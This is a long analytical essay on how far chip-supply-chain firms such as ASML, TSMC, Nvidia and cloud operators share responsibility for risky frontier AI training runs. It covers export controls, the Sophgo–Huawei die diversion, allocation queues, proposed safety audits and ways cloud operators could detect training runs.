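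ASML already looks beyond its own factories when it deals with suppliers. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* states that the company aims to prevent, mitigate and manage harm to human rights and the environment in its "value chain", a term that normally includes customers. The measures ASML reports under that heading concern suppliers, such as following up with every supplier it rated as a high risk overall. Suppliers are easier to check than customers, because a buyer can threaten to take its business elsewhere. But ASML also has some leverage over its customers, because they want to place orders for 2030.

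In its annual report, ASML acknowledges that "success and systemic relevance have increased our responsibility to society." Its examples are mostly local or environmental, such as affordable housing near its headquarters, science education and lower energy use. ASML's *Responsible AI* describes the company as "one of the driving enablers behind developments in AI" and acknowledges potential risks. Its principles call for human oversight, safety and accountability, but the policy behind them covers the AI that ASML itself develops and uses, so ASML could follow every principle while its machines made chips for a reckless AI lab.

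### Zeiss, Trumpf and the next supplier back

Anyone who holds ASML most responsible because nobody can replace it has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to ASML's own suppliers. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts from about 2,000 companies, some 200 of them main suppliers. Two German firms, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the lasers that hit tin to produce the EUV light, and ASML has no other source for either. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Financial Times that the company would never have succeeded if it had tried to do everything itself. He also said he would gladly spend a couple of billion to raise capacity by 20 percent, but that the supply chain makes it much harder than that.

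A training run that needs an EUV machine also needs the Zeiss mirrors inside it. In the invented example that gave ASML a centrality of 95 percent, Zeiss and Trumpf would each score 95 percent too. They have their own suppliers, some of which may be just as hard to replace. Essentiality alone therefore gives no reason to stop tracing responsibility at any of these companies.

Company boundaries make the result look even more arbitrary. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, an American maker of light sources that had run into difficulties. If Cymer had stayed independent, it might now be another irreplaceable company, supplying ASML with the same engineers doing the same work.

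A better reason to look at ASML before Zeiss is that ASML has more useful choices. Zeiss sells its EUV mirrors only to ASML, so it can do little except supply them, refuse, or try to persuade ASML. ASML can treat chipmakers differently and ask each for different terms. But by the same reasoning, TSMC has better choices than ASML because it knows which company designed each chip. So does a cloud operator, which can turn away a single training run.

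ASML has little responsibility for failing to stop a particular run, which it could hardly have identified, but considerably more for failing to ask for safeguards from chipmakers that need its machines. So it is neither the most nor the least responsible supplier in every respect. Zeiss has a smaller version of the same duty. It can't choose among chipmakers, but it can ask ASML whether it has discussed safeguards with them, and ASML would find the question hard to ignore.

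## What can a contract chipmaker know about how its chips will be used?

TSMC knows more than ASML about where its products go, because it makes every chip to a customer's order. But it never deals with most of the people who use the chips, and in 2024 it learned that one customer's chips had ended up with a company TSMC wasn't allowed to supply. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, the blame a contributor such as TSMC bears depends on what it knew and on what it could and should have found out.

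### A factory for other people's designs

When TSMC opened in 1987, most chip companies ran their own factories, and a small designer often had to rent spare capacity from a competitor. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, offered to make chips for other companies and design none of his own. TSMC promises not to compete with its customers and to keep their designs secret, so rivals such as Nvidia and AMD can send their plans to the same factories. In 2024, TSMC made 11,878 different products for 522 customers.

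TSMC's share of leading-edge production is probably still close to the usual figure of about 90 percent, given how few accelerators are made elsewhere. That figure goes back to an estimate of where the most advanced factories were in 2019, and there is no good recent one.

TSMC uses customers' forecasts to plan its capacity years ahead, and some large customers have paid in advance to reserve part of it. It doesn't publish how it chooses among customers when it can't serve them all. In January 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors he had spent months talking to customers and to their customers, the cloud operators, to check that demand for AI chips was real. So TSMC looks beyond its direct customers when its own money is at stake.

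### What a foundry can read from a design

A customer sends TSMC a file describing the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. TSMC needs to know the size of the die, the piece of silicon that holds one copy of the circuit, and it can use this to estimate the number of transistors:

Approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimeter × area of the die

A 7-nanometer process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a die of 500 square millimeters has about 45 billion. TSMC's engineers may also recognize the circuits that connect a processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). These circuits are often a better clue to a chip's use than its transistor count. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors, while Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion. TSMC makes both, but only the H100 uses HBM.

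A foundry can't always examine a chip closely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US export control rule, acknowledges that contracts may forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The foundry may not see the finished product either, because the customer can have another company package the dies.

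The file also contains nothing about who will use the chip or what they will run on it, let alone whether they test their models for dangerous abilities.

### Sophgo and Huawei

The Chinese company Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators. Since 2020, US rules have stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a license. In autumn 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency-mining hardware. According to TechSpot, two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei had given its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

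TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, notified the US authorities and began an internal investigation, according to AleksandarK's *TSMC Cuts Off Chinese Firm For Reportedly Shipping to Sanctioned Huawei*, which is based on Reuters' reporting. The US put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025. Analysts cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) estimate that TSMC made nearly 3 million of the matching dies.

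The Japan Times (2025) reported in April that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that the penalty can be up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. A $1 billion penalty would therefore require at least $500 million worth of chips, or about $170 per die if the analysts' count is right.

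The authorities don't always ask for the maximum penalty. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for sending Huawei disk drives worth $1.1 billion. But in February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-factory equipment, agreed to pay $252.5 million over goods worth about $126 million, almost exactly double their value, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

The Commerce Department normally begins such a case by sending the company a letter that lists the violations and calculates a fine. Tom's Hardware found no official action against TSMC at the time, and no charge or settlement seems to have become public by the end of November 2026.

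If Reuters' sources are right, Huawei used another company to hide its role in getting the chips, which partly excuses TSMC. However, Sophgo was a little-known Chinese company ordering huge numbers of AI chips when Huawei had an obvious motive to get around the ban. An analyst quoted in Tweakers' coverage of the Reuters story thought the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei was too high. TSMC had also made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the ban, so it may have had an older design to compare with Sophgo's, though its promises of secrecy might have prevented this. TechInsights found the die by opening a finished product, and TSMC could have paid somebody to do the same.

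### The foundry rule and its threshold

US regulators already required foundries to investigate before shipping a chip that would go into a product with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. But a customer could order 45-billion-transistor dies, which would not have triggered the requirement, and have another company combine two of them in one package with 90 billion.

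The January 2025 rule reversed the starting assumption by requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer is a controlled data-center chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption if the US government has approved the chip's designer, or if the designer counts as "authorized." An authorized designer must be based in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries, and must give the foundry information to pass on to regulators.

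The original rule also let the foundry or an approved packaging company overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The regulators chose these measures because the companies making and packaging a chip can check them without taking the designer's word. For authorized designers, the foundry also has to report its sales every quarter and complete a vetting form, which includes a question about whether anyone involved seems to be overpaying.

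The rule is still in force, and it became stricter on November 19, 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the transistor count can no longer clear chips from designers that are based in China or several other groups of countries, or whose ultimate parent companies are. Unless such a designer is approved or authorized, the foundry generally needs a license. The count can still clear chips from some other designers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the measure that tightened the rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of controls from January 2025 that the government had already stopped enforcing.

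The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC has told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a license. Two people familiar with the matter said TSMC now also looks more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. TSMC said only that it will comply with the new regulations. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a report that TSMC has also paused some shipments to non-Chinese designers, but TSMC hasn't confirmed this.

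These checks are meant to keep chips away from China, not to make training safer. The approved designers include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so the chips that American labs use for frontier training mostly pass easily. But the rule is good evidence that a foundry can learn much more about its customers when it has to.

### Who knows what

The table below compares what a typical company at each step can know about how its product will be used. The entries are judgments based on how these businesses work, and individual companies will differ.

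| Supplier | Customer | Finished product | Workload | Particular training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Yes, a few chipmakers | Broad type only, such as logic or memory | Only in general terms | No |
| Foundry | Yes, but a front company can deceive it | Usually | Often whether it is AI; rarely whether it is training | No |
| Memory maker | Yes | Yes for HBM, which mostly goes into accelerators | Mostly AI, but not whether it is training | No |
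| Chip designer | Large buyers, yes; resellers' customers, not always | Yes | Often, for large buyers | Sometimes, for close partners |
| Data-center builder | Yes | Size and power of the cluster | Often | Rarely |
| Cloud operator | Yes, though not always the real user | Yes | Often | Often, at least when it hosts a large one |

Suppliers nearer the bottom of the table know more about particular runs, but the improvement is uneven because knowledge depends on how specialized a supplier's product is as well as on its distance from the lab. SK hynix is as far from the lab as TSMC, but it can be more confident about what a stack of HBM is for than TSMC can be about an average wafer, because HBM has few uses outside AI.

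Companies closer to the lab may not know how their chips will be used either. Nvidia sells finished accelerators, but it did not put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for suspected chip diversion, on its no-sell list until June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

### Certain, but not specific

Like ASML, TSMC can be practically certain that some of its output will be used for frontier training, though it can't say which part. It reports revenue from AI accelerators, which it has defined as chips for "AI training and inference in the data center" (inference means running a model after training). These chips made up a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025.

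Even if frontier training were a rare use of these chips, a large supplier could be confident that it would happen. Suppose TSMC makes 1,000 batches of accelerators in a year, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of going into a frontier training run. TSMC should then be 99 percent sure that any particular batch won't be used this way. But the chance that at least one will be is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

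Companies further up the chain can therefore know less specifically how their products will be used without being less certain of what they do know, and they may even be more certain. A small cloud operator might not know whether any of its customers will train a frontier model next year, but TSMC supplies so much of the industry that it can be almost sure some of its chips will be used to train one.

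TSMC can be certain that its chips will be used for frontier training without being certain that any of that training will be wrongful. If only reckless runs are wrong, TSMC must also have some reason to think that some labs will be reckless before it can know that it is contributing to a wrong. Published safety tests or the labs' own disclosures about accidents might provide one. An executive who has read these and still sincerely believes that every lab is careful may be mistaken, but doesn't know that TSMC is contributing to a wrong.

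Even if TSMC knows that some of its wafers will go into wrongful runs, selling the wafers isn't obviously blameworthy. Carmakers know that drunk drivers will kill people with some of the cars they sell this year. We don't usually blame them for selling cars, because most drivers are sober and a carmaker can't pick out the dangerous ones in advance. But if a cheap device could reliably stop drunk people from driving, a carmaker that never looked into it would be harder to defend.

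General knowledge by itself therefore seems to give TSMC a duty to inquire rather than make it blameworthy for every run. How much it should inquire depends on how bad the possible harm is and how much an inquiry could achieve. If the harm could be catastrophic, even a modest chance of learning something useful is worth some effort. TSMC becomes blameworthy if it doesn't make that effort, or if it learns that a customer's chips are going to a reckless lab and does nothing.

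An unusual order can give a supplier knowledge specific enough for blame. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug company sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could have needed. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with him to sell drugs illegally. The court distinguished morphine from ordinary goods such as sugar, which a grocer might sell to an illegal distiller without taking part in the crime. Ordinary TSMC wafers are more like sugar, but an obscure company's order for millions of AI dies is a little more like the morphine order. The comparison is far from exact, because a legitimate company might also want that many dies.

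### Culpable ignorance

In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith examined blame for what people do in ignorance. In her best-known example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know this is dangerous because he hasn't kept up with his medical journals. Smith calls the earlier failure to learn a "benighting act," and she asks whether the doctor is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting his reading. The answer depends partly on whether luck can affect blame, because another doctor might neglect the same journals and never treat such a baby.

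In the Sophgo affair, the benighting act would be TSMC's failure to check its customer properly, and the unwitting act would be making dies for Huawei. But TSMC's ignorance is culpable only if a reasonable check could have removed it. If Sophgo's lies would have fooled even a careful investigator, TSMC's failure to check would still be a fault, but it wouldn't explain why Huawei got the chips.

The same condition limits what TSMC should ask about frontier training. Asking Nvidia which lab will use a particular wafer would be pointless, because Nvidia probably doesn't know yet. But Nvidia can say today whether it vets its buyers and whether it requires cloud operators to have a way to deal with dangerous training runs. If TSMC never asks, it can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know Nvidia had no such requirements.

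### Do confidentiality terms amount to chosen ignorance?

In law, willful blindness means avoiding learning something so that you can deny knowing it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a French firm's deep fryer and supplied the copies to American sellers. It hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that it had copied the design. The US Supreme Court held that this counted as knowing about the patent. To be willfully blind, a company must believe that a fact is very likely true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness or indifference to a known risk isn't enough.

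By this standard, TSMC's confidentiality terms don't look like willful blindness. They exist because no designer would give its plans to a factory that might leak them to a competitor, and TSMC would need these terms even if AI were harmless. Promising to keep a customer's information secret also doesn't stop TSMC from learning it. Even a contract that forbids TSMC to analyze a design file has an obvious commercial purpose.

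TSMC may have had a good reason to sign a contract, but that doesn't always justify renewing it unchanged. If TSMC realizes that a term also hides dangerous uses, it can ask for an exception, or for an independent auditor to look at the sensitive information on its behalf. Much of what it should ask has nothing to do with the design. For example, a customer can describe how it vets buyers without revealing how its processor works.

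TSMC has also shown that it can judge a chip's use when it needs to defend itself. After TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip in an AI product from the Chinese company Enflame, World Journal's *代工中國AI晶片關鍵組件傳觸美出口管制紅線 台積電回應了* reported TSMC's reply that the chip's technical features and application put it outside US export controls. TechInsights had by then withdrawn its preliminary classification, and it said its analysis wasn't finished. Whether or not TSMC was right, it relied on the chip's application to defend itself, so it can't also claim that how its chips are used isn't its concern.

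Secrecy causes similar problems elsewhere in the AI industry. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies supplying AI systems often don't pass on what they know about the risks, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. Its concern is that developers don't tell users about a model's flaws, whereas chipmakers would need information from the labs further down the supply chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI supply chains seem to have grown without a plan, which has encouraged people to assume that nobody in them has much responsibility. But people made these arrangements and can change them.

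US export law already discourages suppliers from staying ignorant. It treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and regulators can infer that awareness from a supplier's willful avoidance of the facts. Under the November 2026 rule, a company exporting AI chips to a foreign data center must get information about how the data center checks its own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as telling chip sellers to know their customer's customer. Holland & Knight explain that if the data center can't or won't provide enough information, regulators will presume that the exporter knows of a prohibited use.

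The law doesn't extend this presumption to reckless training, but TSMC could adopt a voluntary version. It could ask each accelerator designer what safety terms it sets for large buyers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. TSMC would then learn which designers have never asked their buyers for such terms, though not which training runs will use its chips.

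## Is deciding who gets scarce chips a decision about who trains?

If TSMC asked accelerator designers what safety terms they set for large buyers, Nvidia's answer would matter most. Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, so it has to decide which customers to supply first. A lab that gets 100,000 accelerators this year can start a frontier training run this year, while a lab further back in the queue may have to wait.

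### How Nvidia's queue works

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 93 percent of it from data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion, and smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses spent $47.5 billion. The Korea Herald's *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* reports that four customers accounted for 61 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter.

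In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Nvidia's cofounder and chief executive Jensen Huang explained how the company allocates chips. Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build. But a customer gets a place in the queue only by sending a purchase order, and Nvidia then fills orders "first in, first out". If a customer's data center isn't ready, Nvidia may serve another customer first so that its chips don't sit idle.

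Patel asked whether Nvidia sells to the highest bidder. Huang replied, "We never do that." He considers it bad business and wants customers to be able to rely on a quoted price even if demand soars. He also denied a story that Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk had begged him for chips over dinner. He said that the dinner took place, but that they only had to place an order.

Huang had been vaguer in February 2024, when he told investors "We allocate fairly" without explaining what would count as fair. In *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, Robison (2024) points out that Nvidia had a commercial reason to sound even-handed, since customers who suspected favoritism might order more than they needed or try AMD's chips.

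Ford and King (2026) report in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* that server makers have told some of Nvidia's biggest customers to expect price increases of more than 15 percent in many cases from early 2027, because of high memory costs. These increases don't break Huang's promise, because Nvidia is honoring existing orders at the old prices and raising the price for everyone isn't the same as holding an auction. Nvidia expects honoring those orders to reduce its gross margin from 74.8 percent to 71 or 72 percent. Huang resigned on November 12, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), and his successor could change the rules.

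A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose Nvidia can ship 100,000 accelerators this quarter and three companies want 50,000 each.

| Company | Ordered in | Data center ready? | Would pay per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | No | $60,000 |
| B | February | Yes | $40,000 |
| C | March | Yes | $50,000 |

A strict queue supplies A and B. Nvidia's rule supplies B and C, because A has nowhere to put the chips. An auction supplies A and C. Each rule leaves out a different company, and anyone who had seen the table could have predicted which. Nvidia chose the rule, so it is responsible for the results it could foresee and can't treat the queue as an intervening agent that made the decision.

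### Who reaches the front

Nvidia's rule favors companies, such as hyperscalers, that can plan years ahead, commit billions of dollars and find a site with enough electricity. Smaller cloud companies often can't do all of this, but Nvidia helps some of them.

Huang told Patel that without Nvidia's support, CoreWeave would not exist and Nebius and Nscale wouldn't be where they are today. CoreWeave announced in February 2025 that it was the first cloud operator to make Nvidia's GB200 systems generally available. Nvidia may have favored CoreWeave, or CoreWeave may have had its data center ready first. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast with the founder of a chip research firm, presents Huang as bankrolling such companies to create a "multipolar world". Nvidia probably wants this because it would depend less on hyperscalers, which design their own accelerators.

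Nvidia's support now includes $32 billion in agreements that give it a share of smaller clouds' rental income above a guaranteed minimum. The company's commitments to cloud services and data-center leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in a single quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). It also provides $105 billion in credit support for a data-center campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases.

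When Nvidia announced plans to invest in OpenAI in September 2025, a spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia would treat every customer as a top priority, whether or not it owned a stake in them. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Nvidia doesn't publish its queue. Even following the queue perfectly wouldn't make Nvidia neutral, because its money can still affect who gets chips. The rule favors customers whose data centers are ready, and Nvidia's credit helps OpenAI get one ready.

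Nvidia's purchase commitments also give it something like a place ahead of its competitors in the queue for supplies. By October 2026 it had committed $390 billion to future supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and the latest increase was mostly for memory. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals that reserve capacity at nearly every stage of production. Patel suggested to Huang that a rival might design a good accelerator but be unable to get the memory or wafers to build it. Huang agreed that Nvidia's commitments are hard for others to match.

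Some of this money pays for capacity that wouldn't otherwise exist. For example, Nvidia (2026) announced that the Taiwanese firm Kinsus will increase its dedicated substrate production for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Other commitments may claim parts that a competitor would have bought. Either way, a lab that Nvidia turns down has fewer other places to buy chips.

How close an allocation comes to deciding who trains depends on the buyer. Huang said that most of the Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud serve outside customers, so when Nvidia supplies Amazon, Amazon still chooses who uses the chips. But Nvidia (2025) announced a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI. Filling that order before another lab's comes close to deciding which lab trains its next model first. The other lab could still train later, because Huang expects no chip supply shortage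 to last more than two or three years.

### Is first come, first served fair?

Doctors have thought about how to allocate scarce resources for much longer than chip companies have. In *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (*Lancet*, 2009), the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel compare ways of distributing resources such as organs and vaccines. They argue that first come, first served favors well-off people in practice, although it seems to treat everybody equally. Well-off people hear about a treatment sooner, travel faster and can wait in line without worrying about work or childcare. The three prefer a lottery as a way of treating people equally, but they would combine it with other considerations, such as saving the most lives.

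Liang's *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder* describes Nvidia's queue with the same term the bioethicists use. The queue favors the well-off for similar reasons. A rich company can order before it is certain of its needs and can pay for a building that stands empty until the chips arrive. Allocating chips without an auction reduces the advantage of wealth but doesn't remove it.

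But the comparison fails in an important way, because patients have an equal claim to be saved and a start-up has no comparable claim to 50,000 accelerators. If the start-up gets them a year late, it may lose money or go out of business, but that isn't like letting a poor patient die because a rich one arrived first. A lottery wouldn't be much better, since it could send chips to a company that has nowhere to install them.

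A patient who receives a kidney also doesn't endanger anyone else by using it. If frontier training wrongly imposes a risk of catastrophe, most of the people exposed to that risk aren't Nvidia's customers, so Nvidia could treat every customer fairly and still be unfair to the other people at risk.

Dangerous pathogens are a closer comparison in this respect. In the United States, a laboratory that wants certain pathogens has to register with the government, and a supplier can't ship them until officials approve the transfer. Sending anthrax to whichever laboratory ordered it first would be absurd. Accelerators are much less dangerous than anthrax and have many harmless uses, so the comparison doesn't justify investigating every sale. But it does suggest that suppliers should consider more than who ordered first when a buyer wants enough chips for a frontier training run.

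### An audit before the largest orders

Nvidia could require an outside safety audit before it ships a very large order. It might set the threshold at 50,000 accelerators a year for any one end user, adding smaller orders together so that nobody could avoid the audit by splitting a purchase. The auditor would check whether the lab tests its models for dangerous abilities, monitors them during training and can stop a run that goes wrong. A cloud operator buying chips to rent out would have to require the same audit of any tenant that used that many.

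This would need only a small change to the queue. Nvidia already lets another customer go first when a buyer's data center isn't ready, and it could treat a missing audit the same way. The buyer would keep its place but receive no chips until it passed the audit. In the invented example, if only company C had an auditor, C would get its chips now, and A and B would have a strong reason to hire one.

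At $40,000 each, 100,000 accelerators cost $4 billion, so a $10 million audit would add only a quarter of one percent. Delay and the risk of exposing a lab's secrets would be greater drawbacks. Like the memory makers, Nvidia would lose little by setting conditions during a shortage. But total training wouldn't fall, because the next customer would take the withheld chips. The policy would reduce risk only if that customer were more careful, or if labs improved their safeguards to pass the audit.

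If Nvidia didn't want to change the queue, it could start by asking for an audit before it agrees to investments and credit guarantees, which it negotiates one at a time. Its stakes in other companies were worth $109.7 billion in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Nvidia is also harder to excuse in these deals than when it fills an ordinary order, because it has chosen a particular company to help.

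### Could Nvidia really do this?

Competition law is a serious obstacle for Nvidia too, but the ban on joint boycotts that the memory makers face wouldn't apply, because Nvidia would be acting alone. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the US Supreme Court held that a company may generally choose its customers if it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. European law is stricter with dominant companies. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids them from abusing their position, for instance by treating similar customers differently without a good reason.

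Safety isn't automatically a good enough reason. In *Hilti v Commission* (1991), a dominant maker of nail guns defended its efforts to keep competitors' nails out of its tools by claiming those nails were dangerous. The court replied that Britain had laws and authorities to deal with dangerous products, so it wasn't Hilti's job to eliminate them on its own initiative. Nvidia would have a stronger case, because Hilti's policy protected its own sales of nails, while an audit requirement might lose Nvidia some customers. But a regulator would be suspicious if companies that Nvidia partly owned always seemed to pass. To have much chance of defending the policy, Nvidia would have to publish the criteria, apply them to every large buyer and let an independent auditor decide who passes.

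Huang has another reason for staying neutral. He told Patel that it isn't Nvidia's job to pick winners, and that when it invests in one developer of AI models it tries to invest in all of them. Nvidia was once one of about 60 graphics companies, he said, and anyone choosing among them would have expected it to fail. This is a sensible reason to be humble about which companies will succeed, but an auditor can see that a lab has no way to stop a dangerous training run without knowing which lab will make the most money.

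Nvidia's leaders haven't always insisted on neutrality, either. The German article *NVIDIA-Aktie unter Beobachtung* reports that Huang said in December 2025 that American companies should get the best chips, get the most of them and get them first. He seems to have been talking about the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to give American buyers first refusal. A government would have more authority than Nvidia to set priorities based on nationality or safety, and its rules would be better than Nvidia's own. Until there are such rules, though, Nvidia has to allocate chips somehow, and its current method ignores safety while being no more democratic than one that considered it.

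When Nvidia sells through clouds and resellers, it can also object, often truthfully, that it knows too little about what its customers do, and some buyers lie about where the chips are going. But it knows a great deal about the largest labs. Huang described the number of Nvidia engineers working with AI labs as "insane" and said they often double the speed of a lab's software. Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* reports that Nvidia obtained "rare access" to the lab's secret research before investing and agreeing to supply enough hardware to increase the lab's computing power about tenfold. If Nvidia can inspect a lab's research before investing, it can also ask to see a safety audit.

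On Kutz's view, a company whose engineers help a lab tune its software looks more like a participant in the lab's project than one that only ships hardware. Some of the work Nvidia's engineers do speeds up running finished models rather than training, so it doesn't make Nvidia a participant in every frontier training run. But Nvidia may know about particular runs. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Huang publicly celebrated that OpenAI had trained it on Nvidia hardware. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 accelerators.

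A lab might refuse an audit and buy chips from Nvidia's rivals instead, and a reckless lab would be the most eager to do so. Anthropic already does much of its computing on accelerators from Google and Amazon. However, a lab can't move a frontier training run quickly, and Nvidia's advance purchases make it harder for rivals to build enough chips for everyone who might want to switch. The risk of labs leaving is therefore a reason to keep the audit quick and reasonable, but not a reason to sell chips without conditions.

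### What Nvidia promised at the White House

On September 29, 2026, Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

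Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It also agreed to have an internal team check these controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies don't have to use the same auditor or testing method.

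These promises apply to Nvidia because it develops AI models as well as chips. None of them concerns what its customers do with the chips. Under the accord, every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely" and should earn its customers' trust, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes earlier voluntary promises by Nvidia and seven other companies, which also concerned the development of AI.

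But the accord does make an audit requirement easier to introduce. The other five signatories all use Nvidia's accelerators and have all promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator. If Nvidia asked for proof before shipping their largest orders, it would only be holding them to that promise. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings are an obvious place for Nvidia to suggest the requirement, as long as the signatories don't agree among themselves to cut anyone off.

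In November 2026, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security, export controls and trade risks. It will meet at least quarterly and hire independent experts. So Nvidia's directors now supervise some decisions about who may receive its chips, but the committee's stated task doesn't include assessing whether an American lab that buys the chips legally will train its models safely.

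## Can a cloud operator see a dangerous training run and stop it?

Nvidia loses most of its control over a chip after shipping it. A cloud operator keeps the chips in its own data center, so it can monitor how heavily they are being used and switch them off in the middle of a training run. Whether this gives the operator more responsibility than Nvidia depends on how much it can tell about a customer's work without inspecting the contents, and on what stopping a run would achieve.

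### What the records show

Cloud operators normally promise not to inspect a customer's code, data or models, but they need plenty of other information to bill accurately, catch fraud and keep their machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which drew on six interviews with commercial operators, concluded that this information is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power it has used.

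| What the operator can see | Why it collects this | What it can infer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Billing and fraud checks | Who is renting | Whether the customer is a front for someone else |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Billing | The largest run the customer could have done | What the chips were doing |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Maintenance | Whether the work looks like training | The model's design and purpose |
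| How busy each chip is (some operators) | Improving the service | Roughly how much computation took place | What the model will be able to do |

The size of a run is a matter of simple arithmetic:

Total operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × fraction of the peak achieved

Suppose a lab rents 100,000 accelerators for 90 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 35 percent of that peak. The total is about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The operator knows the number of chips, the rental period and the peak speed from its own bills and the chip's specifications. Even if it doesn't know what percentage of the peak the lab achieves, it can assume 100 percent and get an upper limit of 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

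Training also looks different from other work. Thousands of chips run at a fairly constant load for weeks and exchange data with one another in regular patterns, but send little to the outside world. When the public uses a finished model, the load varies with demand and the chips constantly exchange data with users.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, using nine routine readings from each chip, such as its temperature and power draw. The program was much less accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, so they don't show how well the method would work on a frontier cluster.

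A building's total power draw may also reveal a training run. The chips in a training run alternate between calculating and sharing their results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter outside the operator's control could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. But they used simulated data, and the meter detects only the rhythm, which some other kinds of computing also produce.

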